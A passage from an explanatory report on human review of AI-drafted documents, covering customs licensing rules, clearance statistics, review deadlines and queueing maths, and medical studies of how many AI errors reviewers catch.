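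A broker's correction can also affect later shipments. *MADP* adds human corrections to the model's instructions and applies them to similar documents still in the queue. This saves work when the correction is right, but a wrong one could spread to other entries before anyone notices.

### Who may choose the last four digits

In the example, a licensed broker uses the software. A January 2026 ruling by US customs (CBP), HQ H350722, limits what an unlicensed company may do with similar software. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, offering a tool that suggests codes only to six digits is not customs business, because the tool gives general information unconnected to an actual import. Suggesting eight or ten digits to customers who have hired a broker through the same platform is directing how they prepare the entry. An unlicensed platform could therefore suggest 8513.10 for the lamps,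 but the broker would have to choose the remaining digits, which change the duty by $4,320.

Law firms describe the limit in slightly different ways. Diaz Trade Law quotes the ruling as barring an unlicensed company from deriving subheadings "beyond the six-digit level". Finn says there is some flexibility for a tool that gives only general guidance, operates separately from any broker service and carries a meaningful disclaimer. It is unclear whether this flexibility would ever cover a ten-digit code.

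CBP was stricter about the document reader. Finn notes that using it counts as customs business even if nobody files the entry. According to Diaz Trade Law, renting the software from another unlicensed company would not remove the need for a licence. CBP's reasoning did not depend on accuracy, so even a perfect document reader would require a licensed broker. Licensed brokers may use an inaccurate one, subject to their duty to supervise.

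To judge whether a broker exercises "responsible supervision and control", CBP may consider 13 factors listed in eCFR's *Part 111—Customs Brokers* (2026). Several would suit an exception queue:

- the share of transactions that customs rejects
- the instructions and training that staff receive
- whether enough licensed brokers are available for staff to consult
- how often a licensed broker audits the transactions that employees handle

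The factors refer to employees, whom the regulations define as persons, and none mentions software. Brokers must also use due diligence in preparing records and in checking what they tell clients. But the regulations set no minimum share of entries or fields that a person must check. A broker who releases 90% of entries unread and audits a sample each month might comply, but this is uncertain until CBP rules on such a case.

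Brokers must also conduct customs business within US customs territory, so sending the queue to cheaper staff abroad could break the rules. They must keep their records for at least five years after the entry, so an auditor can compare an entry with its invoice long after filing, whereas many AI scribes will have deleted the recording by then. An importer that files only for itself needs no licence, so the broker's duty of supervision doesn't apply to it.

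### How much clears without a person

The best-known figures come from UPS. Its chief executive, Carol Tomé, told investors that among packages needing "some sort of dutiable clearance", the company cleared 21% without manual intervention in March 2025 and 90% in September (*Earnings call transcript*, 2025). Supply Chain Dive (2026) repeated these as shares of US-bound packages, a larger group. Packages needing such clearance rose from 13,000 a day in March to 112,000 in September, so the number that needed a person rose slightly, from about 10,300 a day to 11,200.

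The mix of packages also changed, because in August 2025 the US ended an exemption that had let goods worth less than $800 enter with little paperwork. This added many low-value parcels to the count. If UPS had still cleared only 21% of the original 13,000 automatically, it could have reached 90% overall by clearing 99% of the new ones. The software probably did improve, but we can't tell by how much from the two percentages.

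Neither percentage measures accuracy. UPS has not reported how many of the roughly 100,000 packages a day that cleared automatically had a wrong code or value, and customs can clear an entry that contains a mistake.

Other UPS figures sound similar but measure different things. Hurt's *How tariffs have made clearing goods for customs a headache for UPS* reports that chief financial officer Brian Dykes put automatic clearance at 97% for air and 93% for ground. In *Proof Over Promises*, UPS announced in 2026 that 97% of its shipments clear customs on the first day. This second 97% measures speed, so it would include a package that a broker corrects and clears within an hour.

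Dykes said that thousands of packages a day needed follow-up with customers, and UPS blamed missing or incomplete information for many of the delays. A reviewer can't supply missing information by rereading the documents. Hurt describes a Kentucky company whose archery quivers were stopped at a UPS hub because they contained aluminium, which was subject to special tariffs. The owner, Seth Poston, said he filled in the extra form immediately but then learned that three of his four packages were being destroyed. The packages may have been flagged correctly, but the follow-up still failed.

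Ryan Petersen, chief executive of the freight forwarder and customs broker Flexport, said the company had cut errors on US customs filings to 0.2%, which he estimated was ten times better than any other broker (Flexport, 2026). Flexport did not define an error or say how many filings it checked. A rate of 0.2% is impressive if it is the share of filings with any mistake. If it is the share of fields with a mistake, and a filing has 30 fields with independent errors, about 6% of filings would contain at least one error.

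Flexport was announcing an AI agent that audits past entries, which it had first tried on its own filings. If the 0.2% figure came from that agent, it excludes any errors the agent can't detect. Flexport also didn't say how many filings people reviewed, so it is unclear whether the software or the reviewers deserve the credit.

### No measured catch rate

There appears to be no published study of how many AI errors customs brokers, customs officers or shipping clerks catch. The closest figure comes from *MADP*, where human corrections raised the share of fully correct documents from 92.5% to 98.5% in a set of 100. That is a four-fifths reduction in faulty documents, but only seven or eight were faulty before review. The improvement also depends on both how many errors the system flagged and how many of those the reviewers caught, and some of it may come from corrections that improved the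 model's instructions. One of the paper's two authors heads AI at Tesisquare, a software company.

*MADP* also reports a 97% automation rate on 955 documents. This rate counts every document that stayed in the AI pipeline, including any that a person corrected there, so it is not a straight-through processing rate.

Choi and colleagues mention earlier research that compared AI with human checkers of letters of credit and reported error counts and processing times. Such a comparison doesn't measure how well people check the AI's work, because automation bias can only arise when people have a machine's answer to accept.

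Lonkar proposes that companies record four outcomes of review: the reviewer corrects a machine error, accepts a machine error, changes a correct value, or escalates a case that can't be decided from the evidence. Accepted errors are the hardest to count because confirmed values look the same in the log whether they are right or wrong, so someone has to go back to the documents to tell them apart.

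## Time limits and the cost of delay

The clerk who found two weights for one container of lamps had to wait for the freight forwarder to look up the weighing record, and the reviewer who doubted the metformin dose had to wait for the prescriber. Both had a deadline to meet while they waited.

The review window is the time between the draft and the deadline for someone to approve, correct or hold it. It includes the wait for a free reviewer and the time spent reading and correcting. Its length depends on outside constraints such as a filing rule, a ship's loading time or a patient leaving the ward. An organisation should record the wait and the reviewing time separately, because a manager can't tell from the total alone whether the reviewers are slow or too few.

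### Deadlines in days, hours and minutes

The federal *Condition of participation* (eCFR) requires US hospitals to complete a patient's record within 30 days of discharge. The history and physical examination must be in the record within 24 hours of admission and before any surgery. Hospitals can set tighter limits. Banner Health, a US hospital group, wants the discharge summary at discharge or at most seven days later, and the report of an operation immediately after the operation.

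NHS England's *2026/27 NHS Standard Contract* (2026) gives hospitals 24 hours after discharge to send the summary to the patient's GP. If an outpatient visit reveals something the GP must act on promptly, the hospital has seven days to send the letter. An AI-drafted discharge summary could wait weeks for a reviewer under the US federal rule, but an English hospital has to send it within a day.

In freight, most deadlines depend on when the goods move. For containers coming to the US by sea, customs must receive the carrier's cargo declaration 24 hours before loading at the foreign port, according to eCFR's *Inward foreign manifest; production on demand; contents and form*. eCFR's *Electronic information for air cargo required in advance of arrival* requires airlines to send a first set of data before they load the cargo and the full set four hours before landing, or by take-off for flights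 from nearby places such as Mexico and the Caribbean.

Importers have more time once the goods have landed. They have 15 calendar days to file the customs entry (eCFR's *Time for filing entry*). They can file the entry summary, with the estimated duty, up to 10 working days after the "time of entry" (eCFR's *Time for filing or submission for preliminary review*). The time of entry can be when a customs officer authorises the release of the goods (eCFR's *Time of entry*).

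Two flags on the same shipment can therefore have very different deadlines. The lamps' gross weight belongs in the carrier's declaration, which is due before loading. The duty, which depends on the last four digits of the tariff code, may not be due until weeks later. If the broker's software gives the whole shipment one deadline, staff will either rush the tariff code or settle the weight too late.

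A ship's master who files cargo information late, or files false information, may owe $5,000 for each violation on top of civil penalties. An importer who repeatedly files entry summaries late without justification can lose the ten days allowed for filing them. Customs may then require the summary and the duty before it releases the goods, according to the copy of the rule on FindLaw.

Some clinical information must reach its reader within minutes. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, requires each hospital to set a deadline for reporting critical test results and to check whether staff meet it (*National Performance Goals*, 2025, in effect from January 2026). One hospital's policy, *critical results*, gives staff an hour after the result to call the practitioner who ordered the test. At a shift handover, the incoming nurse needs the summary before the outgoing nurse leaves.

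NHS Scotland guidance on whole-body CT scans after serious injury sets three time limits for reporting. Major trauma centres should give a spoken report within five minutes. A provisional typed report should follow within an hour, and the final report within 24 hours of the start of the scan.

A department's average reporting time is a poor guide to whether it meets such limits. AuntMinnieEurope's *How to win 'ongoing battle' over CT dose in trauma* describes an audit of 56 trauma scans in which radiologists took 59 minutes on average to report. This average is just within the Scottish limit for a typed report, but individual reports took from 10 to 175 minutes.

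### How long a flagged document waits

Suppose a system flags 22 documents an hour, the rate at which the 220 flagged summaries in the earlier batch of 1,000 would arrive over a ten-hour day. If each review takes five minutes on average, that makes 110 minutes of work an hour. Two reviewers have 120 minutes between them, so they appear to be enough.

The Erlang C formula, which call centres use to plan staffing, gives the waiting time. Let s be the number of reviewers and a the workload in reviewer-hours per hour, here 110/60 = 1.83. Each reviewer is then busy for a share u = a/s of the time. The chance that a new document has to wait is

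B / (B + 1 + a + a²/2! + … + aˢ⁻¹/(s − 1)!), where B = (aˢ/s!) / (1 − u)

With two reviewers, u is 0.917 and B is 20.17, so the chance of waiting is 20.17/(20.17 + 1 + 1.83), or 0.877. Two reviewers can handle 24 documents an hour and receive 22, so the spare capacity is 2 documents an hour. The mean wait is the chance of waiting divided by the spare capacity, which is 0.877/2 = 0.44 hours, or 26 minutes. The share of documents that wait longer than t hours is 0.877 × e^(−2t), so 12% wait longer than one hour.

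| Reviewers | Time busy | Mean wait | Wait over 5 minutes | Wait over 15 minutes | Wait over an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 92% | 26 minutes | 74% | 53% | 12% |
| Three | 61% | 1.6 minutes | 11% | 1% | Almost none |

Two reviewers are enough for discharge summaries due in 24 hours, but too few for documents due within an hour, because one in eight of those would still be in the queue at the deadline.

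The formula assumes that documents arrive at random around a steady average, that review times vary widely around a mean of five minutes (an exponential distribution), and that either reviewer can take the next document in line. It also assumes that reviewers take no breaks, that no document leaves the queue unreviewed, and that the queue has been running long enough to settle. Real queues break these assumptions, so actual waits can be longer or shorter. If a ward discharges most of its patients after lunch, the afternoon wait will be longer than 26 minutes. If a shift starts with an empty queue, waits will be shorter for the first few hours. If every review took exactly five minutes, the mean wait would be roughly half as long. The five minutes also exclude time spent waiting for a prescriber or forwarder to reply.

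Two reviewers can barely keep up with 22 flags an hour. If the average review took more than 5 minutes 27 seconds, documents would arrive faster than the reviewers could clear them, and the queue would grow until the end of the shift. A slightly higher threshold for release that cut the flags to 20 an hour would reduce the mean wait from 26 minutes to 11.

Sharing the queue also shortens the wait. If each reviewer handled a separate stream of 11 documents an hour, the mean wait would be 55 minutes, because one reviewer could be idle while the other had a backlog. Clinicians who sign their own AI scribe notes have separate queues, since a colleague who was not in the room can't take over the note.

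When only some documents are urgent, the order of work matters as much as the number of reviewers. Suppose one in five documents is urgent and reviewers always take those next. With two reviewers, urgent documents would wait less than three minutes on average, and the others would wait 32 minutes. A hospital could therefore meet a short time limit for handover summaries without hiring anyone, as long as the other documents can wait.

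Otherwise, the case for a third reviewer depends on what delay costs. If each five-minute review costs $4 in wages, as in the earlier broker example, another reviewer costs $48 an hour. Each hour, that reviewer would shorten the wait for 22 documents by about 25 minutes each, or about nine hours in total. The extra reviewer is worth the wages if delaying one document by an hour costs more than about $5.30. It probably costs more than that for a container about to miss its ship, and much less for a clinic note that nobody will open until next month.

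### The price of hurrying

Managers could also shorten the queue by asking the two reviewers to work faster. At four minutes per document, the mean wait would fall below five minutes, and managers would not have to pay a third reviewer. The saving disappears if the reviewers miss even slightly more errors.

In the earlier batch, 85 of the 220 flagged summaries were wrong, or 8.5 an hour. If an uncaught error costs $400, each percentage point off the catch rate costs $34 an hour. A fall of 1.4 points, say from 60% to 58.6%, would cancel out the $48 an hour saved by not hiring. A hospital would need a very large sample to detect a drop that small.

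The trauma audit gives some idea of quality under time pressure, though it covers people checking reports written by other people. Senior radiologists agreed with 84% of the preliminary reports and found only minor discrepancies in the rest. These totals can't show whether the ten-minute reports contained more of the discrepancies than the three-hour ones.

Hurrying may be especially risky when the error is an omission. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and wrote to her doctor about constant nausea. The AI's draft reply suggested that she might need to adjust her diet because of the medication. The physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant. A reader skimming the draft for false statements might well have approved it.

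### Whether AI drafts leave more time for checking

When a typist transcribes a doctor's dictated notes, Oklahoma Administrative Code's *Promptness of record completion* gives hospitals 48 hours to have the text ready for review. Software has removed most of that wait, which should leave more of the allowed time for checking, but studies of AI-drafted replies to patients suggest that the gain can be small.

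NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports on more than 55,000 patient messages sent between October 2023 and August 2024. The software drafted a reply to each message, and staff used the draft in 19.4% of the cases where they saw one. The median response time was 331 seconds with a draft and 355 seconds without, a 7% reduction. The researchers found that reading, editing or ignoring drafts often used up the time saved.

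If staff use a fifth of the drafts and save 24 seconds on each, spending six seconds on each draft they reject cancels the whole gain. This calculation treats the medians as averages. Staff also chose which drafts to use, so part of the 24 seconds may reflect easier messages. The models were older than those on sale now, and better drafts would change the result.

The Dartmouth team's newer work, presented in July 2026, covered 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. It compared AI replies with what clinicians would write and found many that were too long, left out follow-up questions or included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, said colleagues save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. But he thinks a draft that needs 75% of its text changed may take longer than writing from scratch, and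 guesses that drafts bring a substantial benefit only when physicians edit less than 30% of the text.

When the researchers trained models on physicians' own style of reply, the amount of editing fell by 26%. Burdick hopes this could save a busy clinician an hour or two a day, but the team has not yet measured how long doctors spend editing. Fewer edits might also mean that doctors accepted more of the draft without thinking about it, which would save time but make their review less thorough.

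### When the window closes

Some documents will still be in the queue when their time runs out, and the software needs a rule for them. The worst rule is to release them silently, because the documents with the most doubtful content would then get no review. If 12% of flagged documents went out this way, reviewers who catch 60% of the errors in the documents they check would correct only 53% of the errors in all flagged documents. Waiting times would even improve, because reviewers would spend no time on the expired documents.

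Air cargo security offers a model for holding a document until it has been checked. Under U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Enhanced Air Cargo Advance Screening (ACAS)* (2025), officials assess the data on each shipment before the airline loads it. If the description is too vague or inaccurate to assess, they ask for more information. If the data indicate an immediate threat, they issue a do-not-load order. The agency tightened the rules after incendiary devices started fires at European cargo facilities in July 2024. A doubtful entry on a dangerous goods declaration justifies stopping an aircraft's cargo, though few other documents do.

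Holding a summary for review makes less sense when people need the information immediately. Under the Scottish trauma guidance, a provisional report comes first and a final one later. An AI summary could similarly be released with the mark "not yet reviewed" and checked in full later. This would require a second deadline, for the full check, and software that keeps the mark attached when someone copies the text into another document.

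The software could also release the document without the flagged passage. That suits a shipment summary for a customer, who can do without a doubtful arrival time for an hour or two. In a clinical document, deleting a passage without marking the gap could create an omission, as The Shell's deletions can. If the ward can't confirm the metformin dose in time, the summary should have a note in place of the dose, stating that it is unconfirmed and who will confirm it.

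Escalation to the prescriber or licensed broker has to begin well before the deadline to leave time for a reply. With a 24-hour window, a hospital might alert a senior doctor after 12 hours.

The table matches these rules to documents. The pairings are a suggestion, and nobody has tested them.

| Document | Time available | If the check is not finished |
|---|---|---|
| Critical test result | An hour or less | Phone through the original result and let the AI summary follow |
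| Shift handover summary | Until the outgoing staff leave | Release it marked as unreviewed, and ask those staff about the flagged lines |
| Discharge summary in England | 24 hours | Escalate, then release it with any unconfirmed point stated openly |
| Outpatient note | Often several days | Hold it as an unsigned draft and remind the clinician |
| Dangerous goods declaration | Until loading | Hold the goods |
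| Sea cargo declaration | Until 24 hours before loading | Escalate to the shipper, and hold the container if its contents are in doubt |
| Customs entry summary | 10 working days | Escalate to the licensed broker early enough to file on time |
| Shipment summary for a customer | Whatever the customer expects | Release it without the flagged passage |

An AI scribe can delete its transcripts before the deadline for completing the notes. If a hospital has 30 days to complete its records but the scribe deletes its transcripts after 14, reviewers have only 14 days to check a note against its transcript.

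If a company receives cargo data from someone else and can't reasonably verify them, US customs rules let it file what it reasonably believes to be true. This would help a forwarder whose customer gave the wrong weight, but probably not one whose own software misread the customer's packing list, because that forwarder could have checked the list.

### Checking after release

A clerk can meet the filing deadline with the best available figures and keep working on a doubtful one, because the air cargo rule requires the filer to update the data if they change or if more accurate data become available. TariffLens' *Aircraft; Air Cargo Advanced Screening; 19 C.F.R. 122.48b* quotes this requirement from a customs ruling.

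Reviewing documents after release removes the wait but leaves any errors in circulation until someone finds them. This does little harm if nobody uses the document in the meantime. In a hospital, though, another AI system may use the record to draft the next document before anyone finds the error.

*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, November 2026) tested how far a doubtful statement can spread this way. The study used the records of 300 hospital stays from MIMIC-III, a research database that predates AI-written notes. For each stay, a language model reworded a passage from a doctor's or nurse's note, then wrote a second version that also mentioned, as a possibility, a diagnosis absent from the record. Other models read the whole record, once with each version, and each time wrote the hospital-course section of a discharge summary. The researchers counted the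 cases where the planted diagnosis appeared only in the summary of the record that mentioned it.

Across six models, summaries repeated a false suspected diagnosis in 2.5% to 31.2% of cases, depending on the model and on whether the diagnosis commonly accompanies the patient's main illness. The main model tested repeated 24.6% of the plausible diagnoses and 16.1% of the unlikely ones. If three later summaries each had an independent 24.6% chance of repeating the same false suspicion, at least one would repeat it 57% of the time.

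The models almost always repeated the suspected diagnosis as a possibility, and none stated it as confirmed in more than 0.6% of cases. Their instructions were to keep a hedged finding hedged, so a model that repeated the diagnosis was summarising the record faithfully. That may be why the two models with the highest accuracy ratings passed on the most planted diagnoses, while the model with the lowest rating passed on the fewest. Buying a more accurate summariser might therefore lead to more planted diagnoses being passed on.

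The error is also very hard to flag later, because a checker such as VeriFact treats the record as true. The study compared general quality scores for summaries with and without the planted diagnosis. Only two of the 70 comparisons showed a detectable difference, and both differences were small.

A clinician co-author reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and agreed with the automatic count in 22. But the clinician considered only 14 of the 24 planted diagnoses to be real errors, because the record gave some support to most of the others. Seven of those 14 appeared in the summaries, and the clinician thought five of the seven were likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. The team had picked the pairs so that about half showed the effect, so seven out of 14 doesn't estimate how often it occurs. Five cases judged by one co-author are weak evidence of harm, though they show that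 a hedged mention can matter.

The researchers also inserted AI summaries of earlier notes, with no planted errors, into the record and compared the results with those from copied human text of the same length. When the inserted notes made up a quarter of the record, the share of supported claims in the main model's final summary was 3.7 percentage points lower with AI summaries than with human text. Rewording the copied human notes with AI had little effect, so the difference came from what the AI summaries contained. When the inserted notes made up half of the record, a judge model rated the accuracy of the final summaries 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale with AI summaries than with copied snippets of human text. The researchers call the effect modest, at about half the variation between runs for a single summary.

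All of this AI text was synthetic, and the researchers used models they could run locally, so the rates may not hold for the systems hospitals buy. The planted diagnoses also used the formal titles of billing codes, which clinicians seldom write out. Each error had only one chance to spread, but in a real record the next model would read the new summary along with the earlier notes, and a suspicion that appears twice may look better supported.

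Correcting a note does not correct a discharge summary that has already gone to the GP, so hospitals that review notes after release need to know which later documents drew on them. If software drafts Tuesday's progress note from Monday's, the useful time to check Monday's note is before Tuesday's is drafted, even though the federal rule allows 30 days after discharge.

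## How many errors reviewers catch

To measure the share of errors that reviewers catch, researchers need to know how many errors the drafts contained. The surest way to know is to add known mistakes, called seeded errors, and see whether reviewers find them. Studies of drafts in daily use can count the errors that reviewers reported, the words they changed and the drafts they threw away, but not the errors they missed.

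All the figures below come from medicine, and most are based on few reviewers. Nearly all describe people reading whole drafts without flags, so the figures apply more to full review than to flagged-only review.

### Four seeded errors in 18 messages

The test closest to ordinary work is a simulation by Biro and colleagues, which *npj Digital Medicine* published in 2025. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics each received 18 patient messages, with an AI-drafted reply to each. They edited the replies and "sent" them, and the researchers checked whether the edits had removed the errors. Four of the drafts were faulty. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists what was wrong with them:

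- One had a typo in the name of a drug.
- One gave out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination.
- One overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

On average the physicians missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts, which makes the catch rate about a third. At least 13 of the 20 missed each error, and only five noticed the ketoacidosis. (These figures don't quite fit together. Fifteen misses on one draft and at least 13 on each of the others would make the average at least 67.5%, but the gap is less than one draft in 80.)

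Only one physician corrected all four errors. That sounds worse than a catch rate of a third mostly because there were four errors to find. Even a reviewer who catches 80% of errors would miss at least one of four 59% of the time.

Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 13 missed each error, at least four physicians per draft must have edited the reply but left the error in. A hospital that treated any edit as proof of careful reading would have counted those replies as checked.

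In the survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts and 75% considered them safe to use, although they had just missed two thirds of the errors. Physicians who miss that many errors are poor judges of how many a draft contains. This matters for several studies of daily use, which rely on physicians to report the errors in their own drafts.

The study is small, with 20 physicians each having four errors to catch. The 95% confidence interval would be roughly 23% to 44% if those 80 chances were independent, but they weren't, because every physician saw the same four errors. A different four might have produced quite a different rate.

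Fox and colleagues report that the physicians caught omissions and objective errors at about the same rate, between a quarter and a third of each. In their own study, the AI judges were much worse at finding omissions than false statements. The physicians' test had only four errors, too few to establish that people don't share this weakness.

### Tests that asked reviewers to look for errors

The physicians in Biro's study had to answer patients as well as check the draft. Reviewers caught a higher share of errors in studies where they were given a text and asked to find what was wrong with it.

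In *MEDEC*, Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2025) had two doctors check 569 texts, none drafted by AI, from a test set in which about half the texts contained one seeded error. Some texts were cases from medical exams, and the team seeded errors in these by writing in a wrong answer. The others were real notes from hospitals in Washington state. To seed errors in the notes, medical students replaced a term so that it contradicted at least two other parts of the note, which meant that a careful reader could find the error without opening another document.

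The two doctors correctly judged whether a text contained an error 80% and 72% of the time. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so these are not catch rates. In texts with a wrong diagnosis, the largest group, the doctors noticed an error 83% and 72% of the time but identified the sentence containing it only 69% and 68% of the time. The lower figures are closer to a catch rate, because a reviewer who suspects the wrong sentence leaves the error in place.

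On the hospital notes, the gap was much wider for one of the doctors, who judged 76% of the notes correctly but identified the right sentence in 42%. In about a third of the hospital notes, the doctor correctly reported an error but pointed to the wrong sentence.

In one exam case, a 50-year-old woman had heartburn, a low blood count and pale skin. To seed an error, the team replaced her referral for an endoscopy with a test for hidden blood in the stool. One doctor marked the text as correct. The other missed the seeded error and wrote instead that the patient needed an HPV test after her earlier cervical biopsy, which may be sensible advice.

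Scoring the corrections was also difficult. The team measured how closely each corrected sentence resembled the reference sentence, so a doctor could lose points for using a synonym. In one case the reference was "Bruton agammaglobulinemia" and a doctor wrote "X-linked agammaglobulinemia", which is another name for the same disease.

Ben Abacha and colleagues concluded that doctors were still better than AI models at detecting errors. That conclusion is now outdated, since the models dated from 2024. One of them, OpenAI's o1-preview, already detected at least 93% of the errors in every category, but it raised so many false alarms that its overall accuracy was lower than either doctor's.

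In a similar test for *RadMatch* (2026), a method of scoring radiology reports, four radiologists marked errors in reports containing up to seven seeded errors, with two radiologists reading each report. They logged an average of 1.3 errors per reading when a report had one or two seeded errors, 2.7 when it had three or four, and 4.2 when it had five to seven. The study compared totals, so some of the logged errors may not have been seeded ones. This was probably rare, because the radiologists logged only three errors in 32 readings of reports with no seeded errors.

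The same study raises doubts about how researchers choose seeded errors. The team had meant every one to be clinically significant, but the radiologists judged 71% of the hallucinations they logged to be insignificant. Reviewers may let such errors through because correcting them doesn't seem worth the trouble, but that is unlikely to explain a missed error about a blood clot or ketoacidosis.

Fox and colleagues collected two more results. In a 2026 study by Shen and colleagues, 12 radiologists looked for missing words that a reader could detect from the rest of the text. They caught 61.8% on average, with individual rates ranging from 42% to 92%. In CARE's clinician study, reviewers working without flags found half of the omissions.

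| Test | Reviewers | What they had to find | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | 20 primary care physicians | Four seeded errors in AI-drafted replies | About 33%, corrected before sending |
| Bedi and colleagues (CARE), reviews without flags | Three clinicians | Omissions from AI summaries, as labelled by GPT-5 | 50.4%, highlighted in the source |
| Shen and colleagues | 12 radiologists | Missing words, detectable from the text itself | 61.8% (range 42–92%) |
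| Ben Abacha and colleagues | Two doctors | One seeded wrong diagnosis per text | 69% and 68%, right sentence identified |
| *RadMatch* | Four radiologists | Five to seven seeded errors per report | 60–84%, if every logged error was a seeded one |

The tests in the table differed too much for their results to rank the doctors. The reviewers who found the most errors had been told to look for them, and in some tests the text contained the evidence they needed. Nobody told the physicians in Biro's study which replies to distrust, and to catch the ketoacidosis they had to question a plausible explanation and think of a better one.

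The rows also measure different things. Only the figure from Biro and colleagues is a true catch rate, because it is based on the final text that was sent. The other figures count errors that someone noticed, highlighted or located. In ordinary work, some of those errors would remain because the reviewer might forget to change the text or change it wrongly.

The two catch rates used earlier to work out thresholds, a third and 60%, are both plausible for planning. The lower rate matches the result of the only test that resembles a clinician's ordinary work. An organisation should have evidence from its own reviewers before assuming 60% or more.

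### Errors that physicians report in their own drafts

In daily use nobody knows how many errors the drafts contain. The usual substitute is to ask physicians what they found.

The most detailed survey comes from the UC Davis pilot, in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024 (Taylor, 2026, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*). The physicians filled in a short survey on 356 of the drafts, typically about four hours after the visit, and reported omissions in 18% of them, hallucinations in 11.5% and "accidental inclusions" in 9.3%.

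Accidental inclusions are things someone said that the scribe misattributed or should have left out. In one case, the scribe recorded an anxiety drug as the patient's when the patient's spouse was taking it. Many of these inclusions are also hallucinations, because the conversation doesn't support what the note states. The share of drafts in which physicians noticed a hallucination is therefore between 11.5% and 20.8%.

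Most of the errors were minor, but 19 drafts (5.3%) had at least one that the physician thought could cause serious harm if uncorrected. One draft wrongly told a patient to continue the current dose of metformin. Another left out a CT scan that the clinician had discussed.

Altogether, physicians reported a problem in 32% of the drafts. This result is consistent with physicians noticing every faulty draft, but also with nearly every draft being faulty and physicians noticing only a third of them. The second possibility is more plausible than it sounds, since Fox and colleagues found at least one error in 96.5% of a set of AI scribe notes when they applied a lenient standard.

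Physicians also disagree about what counts as an error. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which ten clinicians judged whether an AI checker's flags were genuine. Their agreement was 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. The UC Davis survey defined an omission as anything the physician would have included when writing the note alone, so physicians who write longer notes would report more omissions in the same draft.

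The participants may not have been typical. They had volunteered to try the scribe early, and most assessed fewer than the 20 drafts requested, despite reminders.

A more recent study, by Grolleau and colleagues in *JAMA Network Open*, followed AI-drafted summaries through 384 discharges at a Stanford hospital in Redwood City, California. According to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026), a tool called MedAgentBrief drafted summaries overnight for ten weeks and emailed them to the physicians in charge, who could use, edit or ignore them. The software linked every statement to the note it came from, which should have made checking easier.

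Physicians gave detailed safety feedback on 100 of the summaries. The most common problem was missing information (25%), followed by factual mistakes (20%), while invented content was rare (2%). The physicians rated 88 summaries as having no potential for harm, one as likely to cause moderate harm, and none as likely to cause severe harm or death.

These results are encouraging, and the model was much newer than those in most of the other studies. But the claim that physicians used the summaries safely depends on whether they noticed the errors, because a physician who overlooks a wrong dose will rate the summary as harmless. Even if all the ratings were correct, finding no severe cases among 100 summaries is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

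Both studies counted only the errors that people reported, so neither measured what share of all errors reviewers catch. The 11.5% from UC Davis refers to hallucinations that someone noticed and reported, so it is not the share that reviewers miss.

### Why edits are a poor measure

Edits are easier to collect than error reports because software can compare the AI draft with the signed note. At UC Davis, the AI scribe's vendor supplied this comparison for 960 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and signed 143 notes (14.9%) without edits.

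Nobody linked those 960 notes to the surveys, so the surveys can't show whether the 143 unedited notes were correct.

A physician may edit a note without having found an error. Physicians edited 85% of the notes but reported problems in only 32% of the drafts they assessed. If the two sets of notes were similar, they must have edited more than half of all notes for other reasons, such as style or extra detail.

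Ear, nose and throat specialists gave perfect scores to all 26 drafts they assessed. Yet in the 21 notes from their specialty that had editing data, the median share of words changed was 34.4%, about four times the figure for family doctors. They may have wanted a different kind of note. On a dashboard that counted heavy editing as error correction, this group would have appeared to have the worst drafts or the most vigilant reviewers.

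In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) measured physicians' edits to summaries of hospital stays, then had other physicians judge what remained after editing. The study, at NYU Langone Health, was a timed simulation using 100 real admissions from December 2023. Each admission had two summaries, one written by the patient's own physicians and one by AI.

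Ten residents (doctors in specialist training) edited these accounts without knowing who had written them. They had ten minutes to read the patient's record and three minutes to improve each account. The quality standard they followed required the text to be complete, concise, cohesive and free of confabulations, or false statements. They changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the human text.

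Eight senior physicians then compared the edited versions, also without knowing their origin. Two of them judged each pair, for a total of 200 ratings. The human version had fewer false statements in 26.0% of the ratings and the AI version in 9.5%, with no difference in the rest. Most of the differences were slight, and the AI versions were more complete.

The text that needed less editing ended up with more false statements. The researchers suggest AI drafts may lead hurried clinicians to make more documentation errors. In Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, Small says AI can convince clinicians that what it shows them is correct.

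That may be true, but the study doesn't show it, because nobody counted the false statements before the residents started checking. If the AI accounts had contained ten false statements for every four in the human ones, and the residents had removed half of each, the AI accounts would still have had five for every two in the human ones, even though the residents had checked both equally well.

The models couldn't take in a whole record at once, so the software summarised summaries, which often put events in the wrong order. Small and colleagues report that newer models don't need this workaround. NYU Langone has also linked each fact in a draft to the original note. The result is good evidence that reviewers miss errors in a three-minute review, but it can't be used to estimate the catch rate for today's drafts.

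### Choosing which drafts to use

A clinician can also keep an AI error out of the final note without noticing it, by ignoring the draft and writing the text from scratch. In the *JAMA Network Open* study, physicians used AI text in 57% of discharges. The other 43% of final notes had no AI errors because they had no AI text, so they aren't evidence of how well physicians checked the drafts.

Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, used an AI checker to count the errors in 1,570 AI-drafted replies to patients from live use at Stanford. The checker had clinicians' replies to similar messages as a guide. Clinicians had used only 132 of the drafts, which contained 36 errors (0.27 per draft). The 1,438 they discarded contained 989 errors (0.69 per draft).

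Clinicians therefore tended to use the better drafts, but most of the protection came from how few they used. They discarded 92% of the drafts, and these contained 96.5% of all the errors. Discarding that many at random would have removed about 92% of the errors.

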